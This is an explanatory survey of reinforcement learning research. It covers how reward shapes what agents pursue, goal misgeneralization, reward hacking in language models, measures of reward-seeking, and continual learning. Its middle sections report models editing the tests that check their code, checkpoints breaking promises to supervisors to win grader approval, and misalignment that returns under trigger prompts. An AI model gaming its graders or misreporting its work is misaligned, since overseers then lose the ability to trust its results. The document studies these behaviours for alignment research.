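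In one experiment the learner lived for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by 1 for every step on which it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, and this one produced the fittest agents:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
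| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Agents spent nearly all their time hungry, so the top row matters most. In that row, thirst lowers the reward slightly, by 0.04, although thirst itself doesn't reduce fitness. Every reward function that did better than the best one based on fitness alone penalized thirst. If the penalty was too large, agents avoided thirst but didn't eat often enough.

In the other experiment, food was inside boxes and escaped unless the agent ate it while the box was half open. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best of about 54,000 reward functions made a half-open box a little less unpleasant than the usual state of hunger. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, which looks a lot like play, so they already knew how to open them when the food appeared. Agents rewarded only for eating had to start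 learning then.

A later simulation, *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), let reward functions evolve through the birth and death of agents. Smaller rewards for movement evolved when food was scarcer and occasionally changed location, and too much food stopped rewards from evolving.

These results are a problem for evidentialism. If basic value is fitness, the best signals violate the condition for accurate learning. An agent that is hungry and thirsty gains no less fitness on a given step than one that is only hungry, but it receives a lower signal. This bias is useful because the learner has limited time, and with a penalty for thirst it doesn't have to discover that water makes eating possible. So selection favors signals that teach quickly, whether or not they are correct on average. De Font-Reaulx could reply that basic value isn't fitness, and that not being thirsty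 has basic value of its own. The signals might then be accurate, but only because he has chosen the target to match them, and his view would be hard to distinguish from nativism.

### Does learning need value at all?

Evidentialism also assumes that brains represent value. De Font-Reaulx cites converging evidence that minds have simple representations of expected value that guide behavior, but some neuroscientists doubt this. They prefer to explain learning with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. A mouse that learned this way would become more likely to press a lever that had led to cheese, without storing any number for how good the lever is.

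Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, reply that these methods still need value to learn. Suppose the mouse presses the lever, gets no reward, and then finds cheese worth 1 in the next room. If the size of the update depended only on the immediate reward, pressing the lever would never become more likely. So the basic policy-gradient method uses the total discounted reward that followed the action, which is 0.9 if γ = 0.9. That total is an estimate of the action's value, which the learner uses once and then discards. The need for value is easy to miss because many laboratory tasks consist of single choices with immediate rewards, where reward and value are the same.

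Fox and Loewenstein add that policy-gradient methods are not simpler overall. The mouse doesn't need to store a value, but it has to remember everything it did until the episode ends, whereas a temporal-difference learner can update after every step. They trace the need for value to the goal of maximizing expected discounted reward, which both methods share. If animals don't discount at a constant rate, or if they care about risk, value in the usual sense may not exist for them. They suggest asking what kind of value an animal's behavior implies, instead of whether its brain represents the textbook kind.

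They are right that learning requires some evaluation, but this isn't enough to support de Font-Reaulx's view. A policy-gradient learner adds up the signals it receives and then discards the total. It keeps no lasting estimate of anything those signals might indicate, so it has nothing to revise when it reads a label. If brains mostly learn this way, evidentialism describes at best the more reflective part of the mind.

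Some values may not take the form of numbers. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that values also lie in how an agent divides up the possibilities it considers. For instance, an honest person who finds a wallet may never think of keeping it, in which case her honesty doesn't consist in giving that option a low value.

### Could reward feel like anything?

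The account so far does not require the mouse to enjoy its cheese. De Font-Reaulx argues in his dissertation that the common assumption that pleasure is the brain's reward signal is empirically implausible. Research on dopamine gives his view some support, because it connects dopamine more closely with wanting things than with liking them.

Berg's *Why Learning Requires Feeling* takes the opposite view. Berg identifies valence, the pleasant or unpleasant quality of an experience, with prediction error relative to a goal. Learning needs a signal with a direction, toward the goal or away from it, and Berg argues that this direction cannot be separated from how the experience feels. If so, anything that learns in this way has feelings. The argument shows that learners need a signal with a direction, but it doesn't establish the disputed claim that this direction must also feel like something.

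Thomas (2025), in *Qualia Optimization*, looks for a way to measure the quality of an AI agent's experiences, assuming it has any. The reward it receives is an obvious candidate, but this raises a formal difficulty. A designer could add 100 to every reward and have the algorithm subtract 100 whenever it uses one. The agent would learn and behave exactly as before, but by this measure its experiences could go from very bad to very good.

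Thomas points out that the change only rewrites the same thing in another notation. The same eight bits in a computer can stand for 164, −36 or 37, depending on the convention. Most people who think AI could be conscious believe that its feelings would depend on what it computes, so the choice of notation shouldn't affect how it feels. Prediction errors can be rewritten in the same way. Thomas therefore suggests measuring how strongly learning reinforces the agent's behavior. If the probability of an action rises from 0.2 to 0.3, it has grown by half, whatever numbers encode the reward. But he has no general definition of reinforcement, and he doesn't claim to have found a measure that matches what people feel.

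In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that to count as a pleasant or unpleasant experience, a state must pick out something present or imagined and motivate a response that amounts to evaluating it, such as continuing to eat ice cream or backing away from a cobra. He leaves aside what makes the state conscious. Turning left at a junction out of habit isn't such a response, because it involves no evaluation of the junction. Butlin suggests more tentatively that the state must also feed into further thought instead of causing the action directly.

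Many artificial networks fail this test. In the simplest kind of training, a network processes an input and produces an action before the reward arrives and changes the network's weights. The reward has no effect on how the network processed that input, so it can't be part of any experience the network had while doing so. In a mouse, by contrast, the taste of cheese affects whether it keeps chewing as well as what it learns.

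Butlin leaves open whether artificial systems can have such states. Some networks receive earlier rewards as part of their input and can connect them with their earlier actions. AlphaGo has a separate network that evaluates positions it might reach, and these evaluations influence its next move. The evaluations come closer to meeting his conditions than the reward for winning does, and they continue after training, when AlphaGo no longer receives any reward.

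## What systems trained on reward come to pursue

AlphaGo receives no reward after training, yet it still plays to win. Bowling and colleagues' theorem shows which goals a reward can express, but not whether a system trained on that reward will adopt the goal. The corridor agent described earlier, which learned to "go right", is a reason to doubt that it will.

The best-known argument on this question is Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner, an alignment researcher, argues that agents trained by reinforcement learning will not, in general, end up caring mainly about reward, and that people who assume otherwise misunderstand what reward does.

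### What the update does

The essay is about policy-gradient methods. Suppose a network with weights θ gives action a the probability π(a | s) in state s. After an episode, the simplest of these methods changes the weights once for every action the agent took:

θ ← θ + α G ∇ log π(a | s)

Here α is a step size and G is the return from that action onward. The last term is the direction that moves the weights toward making the action more likely, and the return only scales that movement. A return of 2 moves the weights twice as far as a return of 1, a return of 0 leaves them unchanged, and a negative return makes the action less likely.

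Suppose the network in the corridor has one weight per square and initially steps left or right with equal probability. If it happens to walk straight to the goal, the returns from A, B and C are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. With a step size of 1, the update raises the probability of stepping right to about 60% on A, 61% on B and 62% on C.

Over many episodes, small updates like these tend to raise the expected return, so the training procedure can fairly be said to maximize reward. But the network itself takes in a state and outputs probabilities. Reward appears in the equation only as a multiplier on changes to the weights, and the equation doesn't require the network to represent reward, let alone want it.

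### Turner's case

Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward, and he asks what would have to happen for training to produce one. When someone eats pizza with friends, the taste triggers a reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". If the person had instead been thinking "this pizza will activate my reward circuitry", the reward would have strengthened that thought, making the person a little more interested in reward for its own sake. But reward can only strengthen thoughts about reward that are already there, not create them.

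Turner then imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The robot later discovers what the button does. If it pressed the button itself, it would strengthen its habit of pressing it, but its existing habits are all about trash, so it has no obvious reason to want to do this. It also has a reason to refuse, since a robot that came to care about the button would put away less trash. Turner thinks this is also why most people don't wirehead.

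Turner argues that training can select for agents that get a lot of reward without producing agents that care about reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced people who care about food and love instead. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for whatever always accompanies it. If the agent gets a reward only at the goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favors reaching red objects as much as seeking reward.

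Turner concludes that convergence theorems don't apply to real agents, and so don't settle what systems trained on reward come to pursue. The theorems guarantee that certain algorithms will find the policy with the highest return, but only if the agent tries everything. A person who learned that way would eventually have to travel across the world to take a very rewarding drug. Real agents avoid most of the actions available to them.

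His second claim is that reward isn't a statement of how good things are. Practice supports this, since designers often add rewards purely to speed up learning, as with Ng's potential-based bonuses. But a reward can express a preference in Bowling and colleagues' sense and still work in training only by strengthening habits.

The essay shows that being trained on reward doesn't imply wanting reward. It is less secure as a forecast of what trained systems will pursue. Turner later added that it concerns policy gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment. An agent that plans by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward does aim at reward, or at least at its own prediction of it. Turner also grants that some people care strongly about reward, and in a footnote he guesses that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without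 the pleasure. He doubts that pleasure and reward are the same thing, but the guess is still awkward because his test is whether an agent would give up the pizza.

### Why a capable system might seek reward anyway

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that an agent that seeks to maximize reward may have an incentive to rewrite the program that computes it. People can see how this would work, so a sufficiently advanced system could too. This argument assumes that the agent already wants reward, which Turner disputes.

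Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* offers a better argument, based on how training updates a model. It suggests that training may favor a simple goal that applies everywhere, because more situations reinforce it. Suppose a developer trains a model on a thousand tasks. A trick for sorting lists earns reward in a few of them, while a habit of working out what the grader (the program that scores the answers) checks for and supplying it could earn reward in all of them. Turner concedes that a broad curriculum might reinforce thoughts about reward in this way, but replies that it selects just as strongly for doing the tasks.

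That reply works only if the grader is perfect. Suppose the grader accepts a faulty answer and rejects the correct one in 20 of the thousand tasks. A model whose goal is to do the tasks properly will earn reward on at most 980, while one whose goal is to satisfy the grader can earn it on all of them. Such mistakes make the goal of earning reward fit the training better than the goal of doing the task.

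Turner's point about which thoughts training can strengthen is also weaker for language models. His trash robot had no thoughts about reward, but a language model has read about graders, tests and reward functions before its reinforcement learning starts. If it sometimes reasons about the grader and this raises its score, then by Turner's account the update will make such reasoning more common. He noted in 2022 that he had not yet tried to analyze pretrained models.

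Even if this argument is right, it doesn't show that models would pursue reward in particular. Redwood Research describes models that might instead seek a high return on each action, or seek to be the version that developers deploy. If the only reward comes at the end of an episode and there is no discounting, every action's return equals the episode's reward. A model that seeks a high return on its current action would then ordinarily behave the same as one that seeks a high reward for the whole episode.

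*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes a small experiment that fits neither picture very well. Its agents received reward for satisfying internal needs, which resembled the setpoints of Juechems and Summerfield. They could also take an easy action that reset those needs. The agents learned to use it and stopped solving their task, although solving the task was optimal under the same reward. An agent devoted to the task would have kept working, and so would a perfect maximizer of reward. These agents apparently got stuck on something easy that had worked. Turner worried that agents might find such a shortcut by accident early in training, and advised keeping it out of reach until they could understand its effects.

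### Running past the coin

The classic experiments on this question used video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gave a reward of 10, and everything else gave 0. The levels varied widely, but during training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

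When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles, ran to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. Unlike agents that hack their reward, these agents scored badly on a correct reward.

Their other games produced similar mistakes:

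- In one maze, agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. Offered a yellow gem and a red line instead, they went for the gem 89% of the time.
- In another, agents got a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When keys became plentiful, the agents went out of their way to collect all of them before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless.

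The first agent couldn't have learned from the reward whether color or shape mattered, because the two always went together during training. The second agent learned to pursue something that had only been a means to reward.

The designers of CoinRun rewarded the agent for reaching the coin, but it is harder to say what goal the agent learned. Its network had an actor, which chose the actions, and a critic, which estimated the value function. Across 950 images, the critic gave much higher values to positions by the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it kept running right in all 114 cases, away from the positions its critic rated most highly.

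A defender of reward can blame the training levels, and the evidence partly supports this. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find coins anywhere. So agents can learn the intended goal from reward if training separates that goal from its substitutes. But the designer has to know what the substitutes are, which is easy when the goal is a coin and the substitute is a wall, and much harder when the goal is honesty.

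These agents also had simple networks that reacted to pixels. Their failures show that a correct reward isn't enough to produce the right goal. We can't infer from them whether a system that can reason about its training would come to pursue the task, some substitute or reward itself.

### The same hack under different descriptions

Language models reason about their training, and developers regularly catch them reward hacking. For example, a model might edit the tests that check its code instead of fixing the code. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in production training which suggested that its effects extend beyond the hacked tasks. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) summarize this line of work as showing that training on open reward hacking makes models misbehave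 in other situations too, because they come to treat the grader's approval as separate from doing the task.

The Anthropic study also tested a remedy called inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the hack is acceptable, or even asking for it. According to Højmark and colleagues, this partly prevents the wider misbehavior by narrowing the gap between what developers ask for and what they reward.

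*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports the same pattern in a later set of training runs. Misalignment rose clearly when models began to hack, but not in runs where they never learned to. Models that hacked under prompts presenting hacking as aligned behavior scored very similarly to models that never hacked.

A few words in the prompt may matter so much because, for a language model, the state s in the policy-gradient equation includes the prompt. Rewarding a hack that the prompt permits makes hacking more likely *given permission*, while rewarding a hack that the prompt doesn't mention makes hacking more likely without permission. How either change affects behavior in new situations depends on how the network generalizes. Models rewarded for the same kind of hack turned out quite differently, which is good evidence for Turner's view that reward doesn't by itself specify what a system learns to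 pursue.

The remedy also works without reinforcement learning. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to imitate solutions to coding problems, all of which cheated by hard-coding the answer to the visible test. They added instructions to the training prompts asking for code that passes only that test. With two of the four instructions, the trained model wrote correct code more often than it had before training. Instructions on unrelated subjects worked much worse, so the effect doesn't come just from changing the prompt between training and testing. The method can be sensitive to wording, though. In another experiment, on flattering users who get their sums wrong, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

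Inoculated models may still have learned the bad behavior. Another paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), examined models trained on insecure code under a prompt that called them malicious and evil. They behaved well by default, but the system prompt "You are evil" easily brought the misbehavior back, and prompts that merely mentioned writing code did so to some degree. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) likewise warns that common remedies can hide misalignment, which then reappears when the context contains certain triggers.

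It is also not enough for the model to believe that hacking is fine. In *Shallow Beliefs*, researchers trained a model on invented documents saying that reward hacking is compatible with being aligned. The model then defended this view in direct questioning and in debate, and judged its own hacks more favorably. But the belief did not inoculate it, as the paper's full title states. The instructions a model is following when training reinforces an action seem to matter more here than what the model will say about that action.

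### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The hacking experiments show that training on reward can have broad effects, but they don't show whether the models pursue reward. When the grader rewards helpful behavior, a model whose goal is to please the grader behaves the same as one whose goal is to help the user. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI distinguished these goals by changing what models believe about the grader.

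The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's automatic grader prefers one style of Python code and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. They then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. They count the model as reward-seeking if each copy writes in the style it believes the grader prefers. The documents never describe an AI system acting on such preferences, so the model can't imitate what it read. The grader and the users must disagree, because a model that learned only the grader's preference might reasonably guess that users share it.

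Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three models, one trained to please the grader, one the users and one OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each model was trained to please, but the model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly toward the grader in three of the four tests. They attribute this to that model's training rather than to the method, which is plausible because the original model already favored the grader.

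They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set users against leadership, or either against European law, so the later models hadn't simply become more suggestible.

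The most striking test concerned honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, and then finds that it can't complete its task without it. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other said the reverse. The models broke their promise this often:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
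|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The 9% is more informative about Turner's claim than the 87%, which has attracted the most attention from the researchers themselves. In the condition that produced the 9%, the late model believed that the company's leaders wanted the task finished, yet it usually left the task unfinished. It gave up the task for what it took to be the grader's approval, which is close to Turner's definition of a reward optimizer. This tendency also grew over the training run, as the opposing argument predicts.

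This still does not show that the model wants reward for its own sake. A model could care about the grader judging its work well without wanting to overwrite the number that the judgment produces. It might also seek approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its weights. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both cases as reward-seeking. Their evidence of growth comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and they had to adjust the documents extensively before the method worked reliably. They examined several other explanations, including that later models absorb the documents better, and found that none adequately accounted for the results.

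Reward hacking appears to increase the tendency. Redwood Research's training had led two models to pass coding tests by editing the test files. On short tasks, the average shift toward the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one, a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in the other, a version of Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so at least the first model had learned something broader than that.

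Some evidence also comes from inside the networks. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's findings on Claude Fable 5, whose internal activity differs between environments that are easy to hack and those that are not. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behavior changed and its training reward fell. The network evidently represents what scores it and uses that representation to earn reward, although the policy-gradient equation doesn't require this.

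These tests may become harder to run. In one transcript, a model wrote that it should side with the users because graders would reward that.

### Letting the agent screen its own experience

One possible remedy is for an agent to judge a change to itself by the values it holds before the change, as Turner's robot did when it refused the button. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turns this old idea into a working algorithm. Its agents can make this judgment because, unlike a bare policy network, they keep explicit estimates of reward and value.

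The agent starts with a set of experiences that contain no hacking, and learns its first estimates from them. Whenever a new experience brings a reward that differs noticeably from what it predicted, it does the following:

1. It makes two copies of itself and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without.
2. It predicts how each copy would behave, and scores that behavior with its current estimates.
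3. It keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other.

In one test world, an agent is supposed to keep moving a box upward, but a cell at the bottom gives a false bonus of 5. An ordinary learner ends up collecting the bonus repeatedly while the box moves down. With the check in place, the copy trained on the bonus starts heading for the bottom. This scores lower than moving the box up under the current estimates, so the agent discards the experience. In a variant where collecting the bonus doesn't interfere with moving the box, the agent correctly keeps all such experiences.

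The copies need enough training for their behavior to diverge. A version that compared the agent before and after a single update failed because one update hardly changes the policy. By the time the behavior did change, the agent's estimates already favored the hack.

Opryshko and colleagues prove a modest guarantee. If the agent's scores are always within ε of the return its designer cares about, it rejects every experience that would lower that return by more than 2ε, since at worst one copy's score is too high by ε and the other's is too low by ε. For example, if ε is 3, the agent rejects any experience that would lower the return by 7 but might accept one that would lower it by 5. Nothing guarantees that ε will be small.

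The experiments tested the method in four grid worlds and on three simulated robots, with ten runs of each. Ordinary learners hacked their rewards. Agents with the check performed about as well as agents trained directly on the intended reward, though training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long on the robots.

The agents learned the intended goal from their first, clean experiences. Without that stage, the method did no better than an ordinary learner. In the box world, 300 steps of clean experience were enough to prevent hacking in every run. Agents whose reward estimates were frozen after this stage, with no further checks, did as well as agents trained on the intended reward in five of the seven tasks. Reward conveyed the goal here only because the designers had arranged for the earliest rewards to agree with what they wanted. The check then protected what the agents had learned.

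The check would also protect mistaken values. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent learned to collect boosts repeatedly instead of following the track. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that if an agent's first experiences taught it that boosts are good, the check would not reject a policy of circling for more of them. Another of their test worlds has a bucket that makes every square look like a watered tomato. The method worked there only when the researchers gave the agent a model of the world that the bucket couldn't distort.

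## Learning that does not end

The CoinRun agents ran past the coin because they had stopped learning by the time researchers moved it. Had they kept learning, they might have learned that reaching the end of the level no longer earned a reward. Most research in reinforcement learning separates training from testing in this way. Continual reinforcement learning is the setting in which the best agents never stop learning. Examples include Silver and Sutton's proposed agents, which would learn from one stream of experience over months or years, and the corridor whose goal moves every few days.

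*Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers who study this setting still rely on ideas designed for agents that finish learning. One of the four ideas it lists is the second of the "three dogmas", the view of learning as finding a solution.

### What "never stop learning" means

Researchers long used the terms "multi-task", "lifelong" and "continual" learning interchangeably, according to *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020). In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) gave a precise definition that starts with a basis, a set of behaviors among which the agent can switch. For a neural network, each setting of the weights is one member of the basis. A learning rule, such as gradient descent, selects a member after every new experience. An agent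 is a continual learning agent if its search never ends, meaning that no possible history leads it to act like one member forever after. A problem is continual if all of the best agents for it are continual learning agents.

In the corridor with the moving goal, suppose the basis consists of "always go left" and "always go right". The goal will eventually move, so neither is optimal and the best agents keep switching between them. An agent that alternated between them regardless of experience would also never settle on one, but it would not be one of the best. The definition therefore depends on what the best agents do, not directly on whether the environment changes.

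Whether a problem is continual also depends on the basis. Suppose the basis has a third member, "go to the end where you last found the goal, and turn back if it isn't there", and that this is the best an agent can do. The agent can now pick this member and keep it, so the problem is no longer continual, although the agent moves just as it did before. Abel and colleagues prove that every continual problem, apart from a special case, has another basis that makes it non-continual. They reply that designers can't choose the basis freely, since memory and computing power limit what they can build. That is reasonable, but it means that "continual" describes a problem together with a kind of agent, not the problem alone.

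In a simple experiment, Abel and colleagues put Q-learning agents in an environment that switched at random among ten grid worlds, with a 0.1% chance of switching at each step. One agent kept its step size at 0.1, while the other gradually reduced it to zero. The agent with the constant step size earned more reward on average, which they call unsurprising. A constant step size lets an agent adjust faster when rewards change. If an action has given a reward of 1 on each of a thousand tries and then starts to give 0, an agent that averages all its experience still estimates 0.99 after ten more tries, while an agent with a constant step size of 0.1 estimates 0.35.

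Companies can also deal with change by retraining a system whenever its performance drops. *Position* (2026), a paper on deployed systems, describes this as a series of separate, non-continual problems and proposes a learner that decides when and how to update.

### Four foundations that support one another

Elelimy and colleagues propose a replacement for each foundation:

| | Usual foundation | Replacement |
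|---|---|---|
| Formalism | Markov decision process | History process |
| Aim | A fixed product, such as an optimal policy | Good behavior in response to experience |
| Measure of success | Expected sum of rewards | Deviation regret |
| Benchmarks | Episodes that start afresh | Environments with no resets and no clear Markov state |

They object mainly to the assumptions that come with MDPs, especially that an agent can get back to any state. A Go player can start again and repeat the same moves, but someone who has read a sentence can't go back to not having read it. In a shorter first version of the paper, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) say that moving to partially observable MDPs would not solve the problem.

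One objection to optimal policies is that an agent may have too little memory to store one. If it can't hold the value of every state, it has to keep deciding what to remember and what to discard. Its most useful estimates will then change over time, even if a perfect value function exists in theory.

The four foundations are hard to replace one at a time. Researchers who want an optimal policy need an environment where one exists and the agent can find it, which leads them to MDPs whose states the agent can revisit. Episodes make convenient benchmarks because they guarantee these revisits. They also let researchers run a policy many times from the same start and average its returns. These averages compare fixed policies, which encourages researchers to look for the best one. If researchers remove the resets between episodes but keep the other foundations, they can no longer compute the averages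 they use to measure success.

An agent that can't reset its world has only one life, and therefore one sample of its return. It could instead average its rewards over that life. This works if the agent can always get back to any state, because early luck then doesn't affect the long-run average. Otherwise, the average may mostly reflect where the agent happened to end up. Researchers do rerun whole lives in simulators, but an agent in the real world can't.

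### Regret for what the agent could have done

A history process specifies only the probability of each observation, given the whole history and the agent's latest action. The world doesn't need to have a Markov state, and nothing ever has to repeat. The agent groups histories into its own states, and a learning rule selects a policy over those states at every step.

Elelimy and colleagues keep reward but replace the way researchers judge an agent's success at earning it. They assume that the agent's goal satisfies all five of Bowling and colleagues' axioms, so that a reward for the latest step can express the goal.

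A deviation is a systematic change to the agent's policy, such as "always step right on square A" or "ignore what you have learned and follow policy π". Deviation regret measures how much better the agent would have done with the change, starting from each situation it actually reached:

ρ = (1/T) Σ [E(Gₜ | deviation, history before t) − E(Gₜ | agent, history before t)]

The sum runs over the T steps of the agent's life so far, and Gₜ is the discounted return from step t over some horizon. Discounting restarts at each t, so late situations count as much as early ones. Elelimy and colleagues want this regret to approach zero for every deviation in a chosen set. They assume nothing about the environment, so if the set contains all the fixed policies the agent could follow, the agent generally has to keep learning to achieve this.

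They illustrate the idea with two states, which one can think of as two towns. Staying in the better town pays 2 per step and staying in the worse one pays 1. Moving in either direction costs 10. With γ = 0.5, the returns are:

| Current town | Stay forever | Move once, then stay |
|---|---|---|
| Better | 4 | −9 |
| Worse | 2 | −8 |

Suppose an agent starts in the better town, moves on its first step to see what the other town is like, and then stays there. It does badly by the usual score, with a return of −9 instead of a possible 4. Its regret for not following "always stay" is 13 on the first step and 0 on every later step, because it is then staying. Over a thousand steps, that averages 0.013. Once the agent is in the worse town, no other policy would improve on staying, so by the new measure it has almost nothing to correct.

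Another measure, policy regret, would forever compare this agent with one that never left. Elelimy and colleagues think this comparison makes little sense for an agent that is already in the worse town and has to decide what to do next. An agent has to explore to find better opportunities, and it can't do so without making some mistakes of this kind.

However, the result depends on the discount factor, because moving back becomes worthwhile when γ is above 11/12. At γ = 0.95, staying in the worse town is worth 20 and moving back is worth 28, so the agent that stays has a regret of 8 at every step.

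A more serious problem is that no single mistake, however bad, affects the average in the long run. A robot that drives into a river on its first day will have no regret afterwards, because nothing it does then can help. Yet irreversible mistakes matter most to an agent that can't reset its world. Elelimy and colleagues consider the related worry that agents might seek out places where there is nothing to learn. They suggest slowly lengthening the horizon, so that the agent accumulates regret for staying if there is a way out, but this doesn't help the robot in the river, which has no way out.

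Elelimy and colleagues also accept that deviation regret can't be used to rank agents. In their example, an agent's first action leads either to endless rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always plays rock, or to endless Go against a strong opponent. An agent that plays Go as well as it can may still win less often than one that plays rock-paper-scissors carelessly. Expected return would favor the careless player because of a first action chosen blindly. Deviation regret would show that the careless player should switch to paper and that the Go player has nothing to change, but the two agents are playing different games, so comparing their regrets means little. They concede that leaderboards may still need expected return.

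### Measuring the regret

The agent never sees what would have happened under a deviation, but it can estimate this if it acts with some randomness. Suppose it chooses left or right by coin flip, and the deviation is "always step right". Three right steps in a row have a probability of 1/8 under the coin flip and are certain under the deviation. The agent therefore weights the return from such a stretch by eight, and the return from any stretch with a left step by zero.

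Elelimy and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true regret as the agent's life gets longer, provided that the probability of every action stays above some fixed positive minimum. But the weights can grow quickly with the horizon. If the rarest action has a 10% chance and the horizon is ten steps, a single stretch could have a weight of ten billion. The estimate may be far too noisy to use without refinements.

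The researchers removed the resets from Swimmer, a standard task with a simulated swimming robot, and trained ten agents for 50 million steps using PPO, a popular policy-gradient algorithm. All ten learned for a while, but all had failed by about 20 million steps. The researchers then used earlier saved versions of each agent's network as deviations. Once an agent was failing, the best of these would almost always have earned more from the same point. Unlike a falling average reward, this comparison shows that the agent was not stuck in a hopeless position and that its network could represent a better policy, because it had once done so.

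The experiment provides weaker support for the larger argument. A frozen policy beat the failing agent, so the agent would have done better to stop learning at the right moment. The experiment shows that a standard algorithm breaks down without resets, but not that Swimmer requires endless learning.

### A world larger than the agent

The usual reason given for why learning should never end, even if the laws of the world stay the same, is the big world hypothesis, which Khurram Javed and Sutton presented at the 2024 Finding the Frame workshop. It holds that the world is far more complex than anything an agent can represent, so the agent must rely on approximations. The agent may then do better by continually adjusting its approximation to its present surroundings, which is called tracking, than by converging on a single one.

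Continuing to learn can work much better than converging on a fixed answer, even when the environment follows the same pattern every year. Suppose a forecaster can store only one number, the chance of rain, in a climate where it rains on 90% of days in the wet half of the year and 10% of days in the dry half. The best fixed number is 0.5, which gives an average squared error of 0.25. If the forecaster instead moves its number a tenth of the way toward 1 after each rainy day and toward 0 after each dry day, the error is about 0.11, including the weeks it takes to adjust after each change of season.

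In *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments*, Sutton, Koop and Silver showed the same thing in computer Go and in a small artificial problem, where tracking beat every converging algorithm. In *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar et al. (2025) add that when an agent has limited computing power, its regret per step typically does not shrink to zero.

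One could answer that the forecaster only needs a calendar and room for a second number. Many benchmarks are small enough for this kind of fix. Tang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Forager* that the Atari games on which researchers often test agents need only 128 bytes of working memory, while an early network that learned to play them had 1.7 million adjustable weights. That agent is much larger than its world. Some researchers restrict the agent's size to make the world larger than the agent again, but then the restriction creates the need for endless learning.

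*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by placing the agent inside its environment. One of its examples of a suitable environment is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next color depends on its own color and those of its eight neighbors. This grid can carry out any computation, so a finite patch of it could be an agent, and the grid is always larger than the patch. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes a similar point that an agent that is part of the world can't model that world in every detail, because it would have to hold a complete model of itself.

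The world being larger than the agent does not imply that the agent must keep learning. A thermostat is much smaller than the world and does its job without learning. Lewandowski and colleagues reach the stronger conclusion by giving the agent a special objective, "interactivity", which favors behavior that is complex yet predictable from past experience. They measure it by how much continued learning reduces the agent's prediction errors, so an agent that stops learning does badly almost by definition. For an ordinary reward, the case for endless learning also requires that the reward depend on more of the world than the agent can represent.

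### Two testbeds from 2026

Mohamed, Nekhomiazh and colleagues (2026), in *The Cell Must Go On*, turned the online game Agar.io into a testbed called AgarCL. The agent controls a cell that grows by eating pellets and smaller cells, and has to avoid larger ones. As the cell grows, it moves more slowly and sees more of the arena, so the agent's success changes the problem. The cell also steadily loses mass, so the agent can't stay idle. If another cell eats it, the agent returns as a small cell, but the world does not reset, and the cell that ate it keeps the extra mass.

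The researchers trained three standard algorithms, PPO, SAC and DQN (Q-learning with a neural network), on the full game for 160 million frames. None learned to play effectively. In an easier version with more food, PPO learned a reasonable policy. When the researchers froze that policy, it did well at first and then collapsed, which suggests that the game requires continued learning. With four opponents instead of eight, freezing the policy didn't cause a collapse. Both versions use the same kind of arena and never reset, so the lack of resets alone doesn't make continual learning necessary.

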